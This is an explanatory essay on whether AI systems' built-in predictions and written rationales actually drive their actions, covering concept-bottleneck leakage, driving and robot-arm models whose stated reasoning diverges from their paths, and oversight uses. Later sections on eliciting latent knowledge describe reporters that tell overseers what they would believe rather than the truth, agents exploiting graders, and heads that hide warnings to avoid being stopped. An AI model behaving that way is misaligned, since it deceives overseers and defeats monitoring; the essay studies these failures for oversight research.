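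A drop in accuracy with the correct rule doesn't necessarily mean leakage, since mistaken concepts can also cause one. A model can also pass the test when many of its yes-or-no answers about the concepts are wrong. One model that had learned its concepts from pictures of several similar objects got only 70% of the concepts right on single objects, but 99% of the classes right with the correct rule. Its scores probably still separated the classes well, even though many were on the wrong side of the yes-or-no cutoff. A person who saw only the yes-or-no answers would make many more mistakes than the rule did.

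### Testing predictions that should not matter

An engineer can test for hidden information, or leakage, by letting the final layer use only concepts that have nothing to do with the task and measuring how much accuracy remains. *GlanceNets* (2022) does this in the test with odd and even digits, counting any accuracy above 50% as a sign of leakage.

*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) proposes a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC), which measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a model's decisions. ICC tests what a model uses more directly than training a new classifier on its irrelevant predictions, since the new classifier might extract information that the original model ignored. Schoen and colleagues report that models can match the best image classifiers on common datasets while using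 only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision.

The test works only if someone correctly decides which predictions are irrelevant. Wall colour shouldn't affect which way a delivery robot turns, but if the corridors with blue walls all lead to the east wing, the true colour may predict the turn. An engineer should therefore count as leakage only what the predicted colour reveals about the turn beyond what the true colour does. The test also can't detect information hidden in a relevant prediction. It would catch a robot that put its parcel's address in the "wet floor" output, but not in the obstacle output.

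### What is harder for agents

Most of these experiments used classifiers. An agent's actions affect which situations it meets. Replaying recorded situations avoids this problem during the test, but the recordings still come from the agent's past choices. If a side channel leads a robot to avoid crowded corridors, its log will contain few crowded corridors, which is where the side channel matters. Engineers could add situations recorded under other policies or build them in a simulator. To study longer-term effects, they could copy a saved simulator state, override a prediction in one copy, and let both continue.

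Many agents also repeat one action most of the time, which inflates some scores. If a robot drives straight on at 95% of forks, a decoder that always guesses "straight on" is right 95% of the time. With A_chance at 50%, its completeness score is 0.9, even though it ignores its input. Setting A_chance to the frequency of the most common action, here 95%, lowers the score to 0. The Sidechannel Independence Score has the same weakness, because two runs can agree just by choosing the usual action.

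Average accuracy can hide the cases that matter for a classifier, just as average reward can for an agent. In one version of the task in *Measuring What Matters*, 87.5% of the drawings show the same type of robot, so a model that always named that type would score 87.5%. Before any corrections, the probabilistic bottleneck also scored 87.5%, better than the ordinary bottleneck's 83.9%. Correcting one concept per drawing raised the ordinary bottleneck's score to 95.2% but left the probabilistic one's at 87.5%.

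An engineer who counts changed actions needs many trials to detect a side channel that rarely affects the action. If the side channel changes the action in one situation out of 200, the engineer must test about 600 random situations to have a 95% chance of seeing a change. If 300 tests show no change, the true rate could still be around 1%. The engineer would probably find these rare changes sooner by choosing situations where the side channel has unusual values.

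Some overrides also produce combinations of values that an agent never saw in training. The delivery robot never saw an obstacle without tape, so nothing in its training determined its response to "obstacle" when the side channel reports no tape. The test shows what this robot would do at such a fork, but a second robot with the same training might do something else. Taking replacement values from other recorded situations makes each value realistic, though the combination may still be new. It helps to check that the result holds for several plausible replacements.

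A robot that predicted an obstacle ten steps ago may have stored that information in memory, and overwriting only the latest prediction would not remove it. An engineer would have to override the prediction from the moment it first appeared. If the policy chooses actions partly at random, comparing each action's probability before and after the edit avoids mistaking chance for an effect.

### Which failures each test can detect

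The table assumes that the engineer has chosen suitable situations and enough of them.

| Test | Policy ignores its predictions | Bypass | Leakage in exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the action from the predictions | Only if the predictions don't match the actions | Only where the extra information isn't predictable from the predictions | Yes, by comparing exact values with displayed words |
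| Look for surplus accuracy | No | Sometimes, but can't distinguish it from leakage | Yes, if the true values don't settle the answer |
| Overwrite a prediction | Yes, unless the edit changes how the model works | Only indirectly, when edits fail | Yes, by writing in the standard value for the same word |
| Hold the predictions fixed and vary the rest | No | Yes, unless the prediction alone is enough to cause the action | Yes, if only the displayed words stay fixed |
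| Swap final layers | No | Not reliably | Yes, if separate runs learn different codes |
| Measure irrelevant concepts | No | No | Yes, but only in the irrelevant predictions |

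## Written reasoning as the intermediate prediction in driving and robot models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs actions for a vehicle or robot. Before acting, many VLAs write a rationale, one or more sentences about the scene and the manoeuvre they are about to make. If the delivery robot were a VLA, it might write "A crate blocks the left branch, so turn right." A rationale can mention anything, so the overseer doesn't depend on a list of concepts chosen in advance.

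The model writes the rationale one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It then computes the action a from the rationale z and its original inputs o together:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The second factor depends on the inputs o as well as the text z, so information can reach the action without passing through the text. Designers can hardly remove this side channel, because the words "turn right" don't specify how sharply the road bends. But the policy can also take the decision to turn right from the images, and then the text has no effect. In driving models, o usually also includes the car's speed, its recent path and a navigation instruction, and these may be enough to choose the manoeuvre.

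Recorded drives often can't show which source the policy used, so researchers have compared models trained with and without rationales, or overwritten a trained model's rationale.

### Training driving models without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, assembled about 50,000 situations from recorded drives. For each one, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote a rationale for what the human driver did next. The researchers then trained several versions of one model, leaving out different inputs or the rationale, and scored the paths they planned for the next 3 seconds. In the closed-loop test, the other traffic doesn't react to the car. Higher scores are better.

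| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, writes a rationale | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All inputs, no rationale | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images, no rationale | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images only, writes a rationale | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The version without images planned as well as the version that received images and wrote out its reasoning about the road. The car's speed, recent path and navigation goal were evidently enough to predict most of what a human driver would do in the next 3 seconds. In October 2025, Song and colleagues proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning these models learn to write is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate plans and properly formatted reasoning, did not improve the version that writes a rationale.

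Manalu and colleagues object that such comparisons can't show whether a given model's path depends on its own rationale, because each row of the table describes a different network. A network that never learned to write rationales had to plan without them, but its success doesn't show that the network with rationales plans the same way.

The objection doesn't apply to another experiment in the paper, in which Song and colleagues intervened on a model that was already trained. They replaced the driving decision in its rationale with an incompatible one from another scene, then let it continue to the plan. The closed-loop score barely moved, from 92.38 to 92.17. If the model had carried out the contradictory decisions, its score should have fallen much further, although a path can shift somewhat without losing points. Replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene also had little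 effect, giving a score of 92.27. This model seems to have relied on neither the text nor the cameras, so the result may not apply to models that need their cameras.

In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways movement in the record of the car's recent path, and the model consistently reversed the direction of its plan. They checked the rationales by hand and found that every one still correctly supported the original direction, such as a left turn when the plan went right. Adding a sideways velocity of 10% of the car's speed to the record moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as that velocity would have carried the car.

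Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weights with which the network combines information from earlier tokens. In the last layer, 27.0% of the attention from the planned path's tokens went to the text inputs, 19.4% to the rationale and 1.8% to the images. This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis because nearly a fifth of the attention went to the rationale, and because attention weights don't show how much the output would change if the text were different.

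### Editing the reasoning of finished models

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST published a test that edits the written rationales of four trained driving models. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent short movements. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write a single sentence, and a separate component then produces the path from the language model's output. The two share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning after its supervised training. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, and its planner receives an internal vector instead of the text.

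The researchers kept the images and other inputs fixed and made five kinds of edit:

- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace the text with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- Swap: insert the decision sentence from another scene.
- Rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate: use a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example by replacing "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the way is clear.

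They measured the average distance between the path after the edit and the path the model plans from its own text. Even a harmless change of wording can shift the path a little, so they also paraphrased each rationale and subtracted that shift:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

To make the models comparable, the table gives each effect as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the same model's cameras, which was between 2.4 and 3.3 metres. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of 799 and 349 recorded driving scenes.

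| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

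For AutoVLA and ORION, removing or blanking the text had an average effect of 15.65%, compared with 3.26% for changing its meaning. AutoVLA counts twice in these averages because it was tested on both collections. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. For Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the text had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase, but the three edits that changed the meaning had effects of 14.48% to 19.46%.

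An engineer who only deleted the text would therefore have missed its influence on Alpamayo-1.5. The rationale usually fits the scene, so without it the images probably lead the model to much the same path, and the text's effect shows only when it conflicts with the images. Deletion had the same problem with the delivery robot that turned right for either an obstacle or tape, since removing one of the two signals did not change the turn. AutoVLA's large response to deletion could overstate how much it uses the text's content, because a model that has nearly always had text in that position may plan badly without it.

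It's hard to say whether 19.5% is a lot, because blanking the cameras shows how strongly a model depends on vision, not how far its path should move if it followed the text. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" might call for shifting the path a metre or two, while blanking the cameras could move it much further. Even a model that followed the text perfectly could therefore score well below 100%. A better comparison would be a path that carries out the rewritten decision.

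### When the text matches the path without causing it

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited rationales describe the paths that follow them. They selected the scenes where a model wrote that it would go left or right and noted which side its path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Paths ending on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
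| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

Both Alpamayo models performed at about chance level. On DriveLM, the median endpoints of AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart, compared with 1 centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5.

The model whose text best describes its direction is among those least affected when the text's meaning is changed, and the model most affected by such changes describes its direction worst. Both results can hold because a model's text and path can agree through a common cause, such as the navigation instruction AutoVLA receives. If the instruction is to turn left, AutoVLA can write "turn left" and plan a left turn without the text affecting the path, much as a parallel head can agree with an action it doesn't influence.

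Alpamayo-1.5's results have several possible explanations. The edit test counts any shift in the path as an effect, even one in the wrong direction. Many of the edits also changed decisions about speed, such as whether to stop, and the model may follow those more closely than "left" or "right". The direction test may also misjudge small manoeuvres. For example, a car that nudges left around a parked truck on a road that bends right will probably end up to the right of its initial heading.

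In another experiment, the researchers erased from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new rationales no longer treated the missing objects as present, so the text does respond to the scene. But the new paths didn't always match the new rationales. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's rationale changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't say how common such mismatches are.

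### Conflicting results for Alpamayo-1.5

The benchmark *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) found that the written rationale had no influence on Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers took one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and replaced the rationale with five incompatible ones: caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text controlled the path, the five rationales should have produced different paths.

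The researchers repeated this while masking the images, the car's recent motion, or both. With nothing masked, the five paths nearly coincided for both Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, another driving model. OpenREAD's paths began to spread once the images were masked, and spread further without the motion history. Its text could therefore influence the path, but the other inputs normally overrode it. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed together even without images or motion history. Removing its rationale also left its path unchanged as long as it had both inputs.

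A single scene is weaker evidence than the 349 in the KAIST test, where changes of meaning had a clear average effect on the same model, though many of those scenes may have shown no effect. Still, it is surprising that Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond to the text when it had little other input. A fault in how the replacement text reached the path component could produce the same result. The KAIST group guarded against this kind of problem by reinserting each model's own text through the same route.

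Simulated drives also suggest that the written rationale affects how Alpamayo-1.5 drives. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict from an unfinished rationale whether it will turn out correct. When the rationale seems likely to be wrong, their method steers the next words towards a better one, leaving the driving model unchanged. This raised the share of rationales that another AI model judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult drives, collisions fell from 15.33% to 10.67%.

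Only the rationale differed between the two sets of drives, so it must have affected the driving. The steered model wrote 2.2 times as many statements about braking, and the total reduction in speed after those statements was 2.9 times as large. This is consistent with Alpamayo-1.5 following its text more closely on speed than on direction. It also shows that correcting the text can make a car safer even though the text does not fully explain the car's path.

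Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on their full benchmark, which includes questions about cause and effect in traffic and a path-planning task. A model's accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the error in its paths (r = −0.1), and they conclude more broadly that language and planning are decoupled. But this correlation compares different models' skill at two tasks, so it doesn't show whether each model bases its path on its own rationale. The correlation could be zero even if every model did, for example if some wrote good rationales but translated them poorly into paths.

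### A robot arm that depends on its text

The best evidence that a written rationale can control actions comes from a simulated robot arm. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new rationale before every ten movements. They used LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks in one tabletop scene, such as turning on the stove. They corrupted the rationales by replacing each object's name with another object's name, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

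| Instruction | Rationale | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Corrupted | 76.5% |
| Corrupted | Written from the corrupted instruction | 11.5% |
| Corrupted | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same corrupted instruction and starting positions. Giving the arm the correct rationale raised success by 47.8 percentage points, more than half of the 85.8 points it had lost. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. The researchers had specified this comparison in advance, and success could not have risen this way if the policy had ignored the rationale.

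Trinh and colleagues had also predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of the uncorrupted runs, but the gap was 38.0 points. The rationale therefore does not control the arm by itself. The corrupted instruction may still have affected the arm's movements, or the conflict between the instruction and the rationale may have disrupted them. They add that their comparison both removes a wrong rationale and supplies a correct one. A run with a corrupted instruction and an empty rationale would separate the two effects.

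The inserted rationales also had their start and end markers twice, unlike the ones the model wrote normally. These markers don't name a task, so they can't explain why the arm returned to the right task, but they may have changed the size of the effect.

When the instruction was correct, corrupting only the rationale reduced success by 20.8 points. Trinh and colleagues watched five of these attempts at one task. Two failed, and in both the arm went for the object named in the corrupted rationale. Anyone who can edit the rationale can therefore use it to correct or misdirect the robot.

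### Why the arm needs its text more than a car does

In LIBERO-Goal, the camera image is compatible with all ten tasks. The instruction normally provides all the information needed to identify the right one, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if the tasks are equally likely. When the researchers corrupt the instruction, the correct rationale is the only input that still identifies the original task, so a policy that can use the rationale at all could do much better with it.

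When the instruction is correct, the rationale repeats information the arm already has. This may be why a corrupted rationale lowered the score by only 20.8 points, while a correct one recovered 47.8. The comparison isn't exact, because the corrupted instructions often named objects that weren't on the table, so the arm couldn't carry them out.

Other LIBERO tasks leave less for language to decide. In an earlier version of the test, Trinh and colleagues corrupted only the rationale in four groups of tasks:

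| Tasks | What language has to settle | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten tasks to do | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points |
| Long | Little, because the scene determines the task | 4.7 points |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The Object group may not be an exception, even though its text has to name the object. Each of its ten tasks has its own scene, so the policy may have learned to recognise the task from the image. Similarly, the road, the traffic, the car's speed and the navigation instruction often leave a driving model only one sensible manoeuvre, so a rationale that names it adds little.

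A second study of DeepThinkVLA found that its written reasoning had much less influence. Karnik and colleagues replaced the reasoning in 100 attempts at harder versions of the LIBERO tasks while leaving the instruction intact. The model succeeded 86% of the time with its original reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. When particular statements were reversed, such as whether the arm was holding something, it succeeded 87 to 91% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant.

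The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. Averaged over the four groups in the table, corrupting the rationale lowered success by about 8 points, which would be hard to detect in 100 attempts. But when Karnik and colleagues changed the names of objects, success rose by 1 point, with a confidence interval from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain. An 8-point loss lies outside that interval, so the two studies' results still conflict somewhat.

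In the second study, the edits did change the arm's movements, but the changes didn't follow the meaning of the text. Depending on the edit, the gripper command differed from the original in 19 to 27% of the edited steps. In unedited runs, after the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise didn't move noticeably. Some of the cases without noticeable movement may be harmless, since the model can write "grasp the bowl" while the arm is still approaching it, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

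### Consistent reasoning and faithful reasoning

A driving model can write one thing and do another, so in July 2026 Foutter and colleagues trained one for consistency, using a model called Pinocchio that checks whether its observations, reasoning and path fit together. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which can be judged from what a model writes and does, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the written steps to cause the action and so has to be tested with interventions.

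Their driving model writes three steps: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre such as "turn right" (z₃). In the ideal case, each step depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Under this chain condition, the inputs o appear only in the first factor, so they can affect the action only through the text. If an engineer overwrote "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right whatever the images showed.

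No practical VLA can strictly meet this condition, because "turn right" doesn't specify the shape of the junction and the model has to get that from the images. A more realistic standard would require the text to determine the manoeuvre and allow the images to determine its exact path. But that is harder to test, since an engineer has to distinguish using the images to work out the path from using them to bypass the text and choose the manoeuvre.

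Foutter and colleagues turn the chain into five checks. The scene description should fit the images, the justification should fit the description, and the manoeuvre should fit the justification. The path should fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. They prove that a mechanistically faithful policy passes every check if the judge makes no mistakes. The proof assumes that the policy uses words with their ordinary meaning, because a car that always turned left after writing "turn right" would fail even though its actions depended completely on its text.

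A failed check can expose an unfaithful rationale, but a policy that doesn't use its written rationale can still pass all five checks. For example, the tape-following robot would pass them at a taped obstacle if it wrote that a crate blocked the way. Foutter and colleagues therefore describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

The researchers trained Pinocchio to make these judgements using labels from a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The researchers then rewarded a driving model for accurate paths and for reasoning that Pinocchio judged consistent. They used about 20,000 new scenes from Germany to compare this model with models that received other rewards.

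| Training | Average path error | All five checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 points over rewarding accurate paths alone, but also slightly increased the path error. The path fitted the written justification 71.1% of the time, up from 59.1%. However, Gemini also judged these final results, so the model may partly have learned Gemini's particular criteria for consistency. And because the checks can't detect whether the model bypasses the text when producing the path, the gains don't show that the text gained control over the path. Applying the KAIST edits to the model before and after training could test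 this.

Foutter and colleagues tested how the models respond to new dangers by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to the images of 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio mentioned the hazard and responded to it appropriately in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance, though they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

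Some indirect evidence suggests that training can strengthen the link between written reasoning and action. According to Chembu and colleagues, the reinforcement learning used for Alpamayo rewards paths that match the model's own reasoning. In the KAIST test, swapping in another scene's decision had an effect of 2.2% on Alpamayo-R1, which did not have this training, and 14.5% on Alpamayo-1.5, which did. Negating the decision had effects of 3.1% and 18.3%. The training may well have made the path more dependent on the text, although it did not make "left" and "right" any more reliable. DeepThinkVLA was also trained with reinforcement learning intended to tie its actions to its reasoning, but Karnik and colleagues found that it often did not act on what it wrote.

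Rewarding consistency might also make the reasoning worse, because a model can earn the reward by changing its reasoning to fit its path instead of the reverse. On the cause-and-effect questions in *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, while a general model from the family it was built on scored 70.6%. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward discouraged correct reasoning about unusual situations, because such reasoning doesn't match the paths the model normally drives. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 points below its own base model. This comparison involves a few models that differ in many other ways, and nobody retrained Alpamayo without the consistency reward to test the explanation.

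## What an overseer can conclude from built-in predictions

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained SCoBot agents to play the Atari game Pong, in which an agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past its opponent. They read how one of the agents chose its moves and found that it mostly followed the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

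A SCoBot chooses a move in three steps. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as their current and previous positions. Fixed formulas then compute relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. Finally, an action selector uses these numbers to pick a move. The researchers train the selector as a small neural network, then fit a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) that imitates the network and plays the game in its place. The tree receives no other input, so a person can follow the path through it and see every comparison behind a move.

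In Pong, that path led through the vertical distance between the two paddles. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide. The agents averaged 17.2 points, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play, so their scores gave no sign of a problem.

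To check the explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. An agent that followed the ball should have played about as well as before, but the scores fell to the level of random play. The same happened to ordinary deep networks without readable concepts. These networks' importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles. Someone looking at the maps would have thought the networks were playing sensibly.

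Hiding the opponent also produces a screen unlike any in training, which might confuse even an agent that follows the ball. It is therefore useful that Delfosse and colleagues also trained new agents with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These agents scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could play against the invisible opponent too, so the ball gave enough information to play well.

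This explanation was well supported. The tree used exactly the numbers it displayed. Those numbers came from a program that reads object positions from the game's memory almost without error, so training could not have encoded other information in them. The explanation also implied that the agent would fail in a game nobody had yet tried, and the agent did fail. With a learned object detector, an overseer would also have to check what information the displayed positions contain. For the deep networks, the tree only suggested what might be wrong, and the evidence came from the game with the invisible opponent.

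### Four uses of a prediction

How much an overseer needs to know about a prediction depends on what it is for.

| Use | Must the policy act on the prediction? | Must the prediction be complete? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults during development | No | No | A separate test of each suspected fault |
| Auditing before release | Yes | Yes, regarding whatever the audit is meant to rule out | Tests that hold the prediction fixed and vary the rest, in realistic and unusual conditions |
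| Raising an alarm at run time | No | No | How often alarms come before trouble, and how often trouble comes without one |
| Correcting the agent | Yes | No, if the edits still work | Edits that reliably improve the action, and an editor who knows the true value |

During development, a misleading prediction wastes little more than the time it takes to test a wrong idea. Engineers can therefore use incomplete predictions to find faults, as long as they don't treat seeing no faults as evidence that there are none. They also need to test their repairs, which can cause new problems. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues used the displayed distances to reward an agent for being close to the flags it should ski between. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

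An audit is more demanding because an auditor usually wants to rule something out, such as a robot's route depending on bystanders' clothing. Showing that the robot uses its obstacle prediction doesn't rule this out. The auditor needs to know that nothing else affects the route, or at least that clothing doesn't.

A high completeness score on familiar data is not enough for this. The delivery robot scored perfectly while also following tape. In Pong, a display of the ball's height would score close to 1 in ordinary games even if the agent followed the opponent's paddle, but it would stop explaining the agent's moves once the opponent became invisible. An auditor has to look for situations that break such correlations, which requires some idea of what the agent might be relying on.

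An audit can also miss rare influences by chance. Even if 3,000 random situations include no unexplained actions, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as about 0.1%. If a fleet of delivery robots makes 100,000 turns a day, up to 100 of them could be unexplained.

Built-in predictions can be much less reliable and still be useful as run-time alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 forks are dangerous, and the robot's screen shows "danger" at 60 of them and at 99 of the 9,900 safe forks. An alarm then raises the chance of danger from 1% to 38%, which easily justifies stopping to look. A "clear" lowers the chance to 0.4%, but the screen still shows "clear" at 40 of the 100 dangerous forks. A company that dropped its other checks whenever the screen showed "clear" would miss all 40.

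An alarm can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the robot decides. If a parallel head correctly outputs "obstacle ahead" and the policy doesn't act on it, the operator has all the more reason to intervene. But an accurate alarm isn't enough to tell the operator why the robot is slowing down, because the robot may be responding to something else, such as yellow tape on the floor.

Corrections can also work when predictions are incomplete. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, the right rationale helped a robot arm but did not fully control it. The dispute over benign leakage is mainly about whether corrections stay reliable when a model has other information.

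The person or program correcting a prediction also has to know the right answer. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o, released in 2024, label the concepts in a grid world with a locked door. Its labels were wrong 30% of the time, compared with 5% for a concept predictor trained on accurate labels. Letting GPT-4o overwrite that predictor's outputs would probably have made them worse. Newer models may label much better, but engineers should still compare the corrector's error rate with the predictor's before letting it overwrite anything.

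### Heads that learn what labellers would say

Most concept heads learn from labels that people provide, which causes a problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The network must represent the tampering in some way to predict the footage correctly.

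The obvious remedy is to add a head, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, that shares the network's internal features and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can label the answers for simple scenes that they fully understand. But at least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels perfectly:

- A direct translator turns the network's own information about the diamond into an answer.
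- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If a plan makes the camera show a diamond that is gone, and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". When people make labelling mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

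If the reporter did answer honestly, an overseer could reject a plan on a "no" alone, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked. Incomplete predictions are useful as alarms for the same reason. But a "yes" from a human simulator adds nothing to what the person watching the footage already believes.

One proposal in a later contest for solutions was to reward reporters whose answers respond strongly to the network's internal state, since a human simulator might ignore most of it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without describing it.

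Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved the argument formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider agents that earn the most reward available however conditions change, and an evaluator that rewards the answer it believes is true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to anticipate, every such agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess, because an honest agent would lose reward wherever the evaluator was wrong.

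Another theorem covers an evaluator who is always right during training but wrong in some other situation. Honest answers and the evaluator's answers then earn the same reward throughout training. A training method that considers only how well the agent performs can't distinguish an honest agent from one that gives the evaluator's answers, so it may produce either. "Impossibility" here means that such a method can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't establish how often the method would fail, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal features.

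Even perfect labels can fail to show what drives a policy, because they describe the world and not what the agent represents. Suppose the delivery robot's policy treats a dark shadow as a crate. Labellers correctly mark the scene "clear", and a parallel head with enough capacity learns to output "clear" for such shadows. The robot then turns right to avoid a crate that isn't there, while its screen shows "clear". More accurate labels would make the screen less useful for explaining the turn, even though it would describe the corridor better.

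A strict bottleneck avoids this mismatch because the policy has to act on the head's output. But if labellers consistently mistake glass doors for open corridors, the head will probably do the same and the robot will drive into the door. The screen would then correctly show why the robot crashed, though it would not have warned anyone.

Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that heads learn the errors in their training labels. When they trained concept predictors on GPT-4o's labels, the predictors' error rates closely matched GPT-4o's in three of five environments. In the locked-door world, for example, the rates were 31% and 30%. Similar rates would be expected if the predictors had learned to label as GPT-4o does, but they don't prove that both made the same mistakes.

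Other experiments suggest that a simple head can recover what a model represents even when the model's output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the models accepted sums whose first digit was too high by one when the prompt named Bob. The researchers then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

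The best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, whereas probes that had learned only to predict the model's output should have repeated Bob's errors. Excluding two tasks where the gap was too small to measure reliably, recovery ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on two other tasks. The average was 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

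These results are evidence against the idea that a head trained on questions people can check must fail on harder ones. But the errors came from light additional training, so the models probably still represented the correct answers much as before. A large head trained on complicated scenes can also fail in more ways than a linear probe, which is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning in any detail.

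### Rewarding good-looking predictions

Rewarding an agent when its predictions match what later happens favours accuracy, but if a person or another model grades how sensible the predictions look, the agent can get more reward by learning to exploit what the grader overlooks. Foutter and colleagues' consistency reward has this weakness, since a policy can write consistent reasoning without using it.

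The pressure can also be unintended. Suppose an operator stops the delivery robot whenever its screen shows "obstacle ahead", and each stop reduces its reward. At one fork, the chance of an obstacle is 60%. If the head outputs 0.60, its average concept error, measured with the usual logarithmic penalty, is 0.673. If it outputs 0.49, the screen shows "clear" and the average error rises by only 0.024, to 0.697. With a weight of 1 on the concept error, joint training favours the lower output whenever avoiding the stop adds more than 0.024 to expected reward, after allowing for the risk of a crash. The head would stay nearly as accurate, but the screen would no longer warn of obstacles that are only slightly more likely than not.

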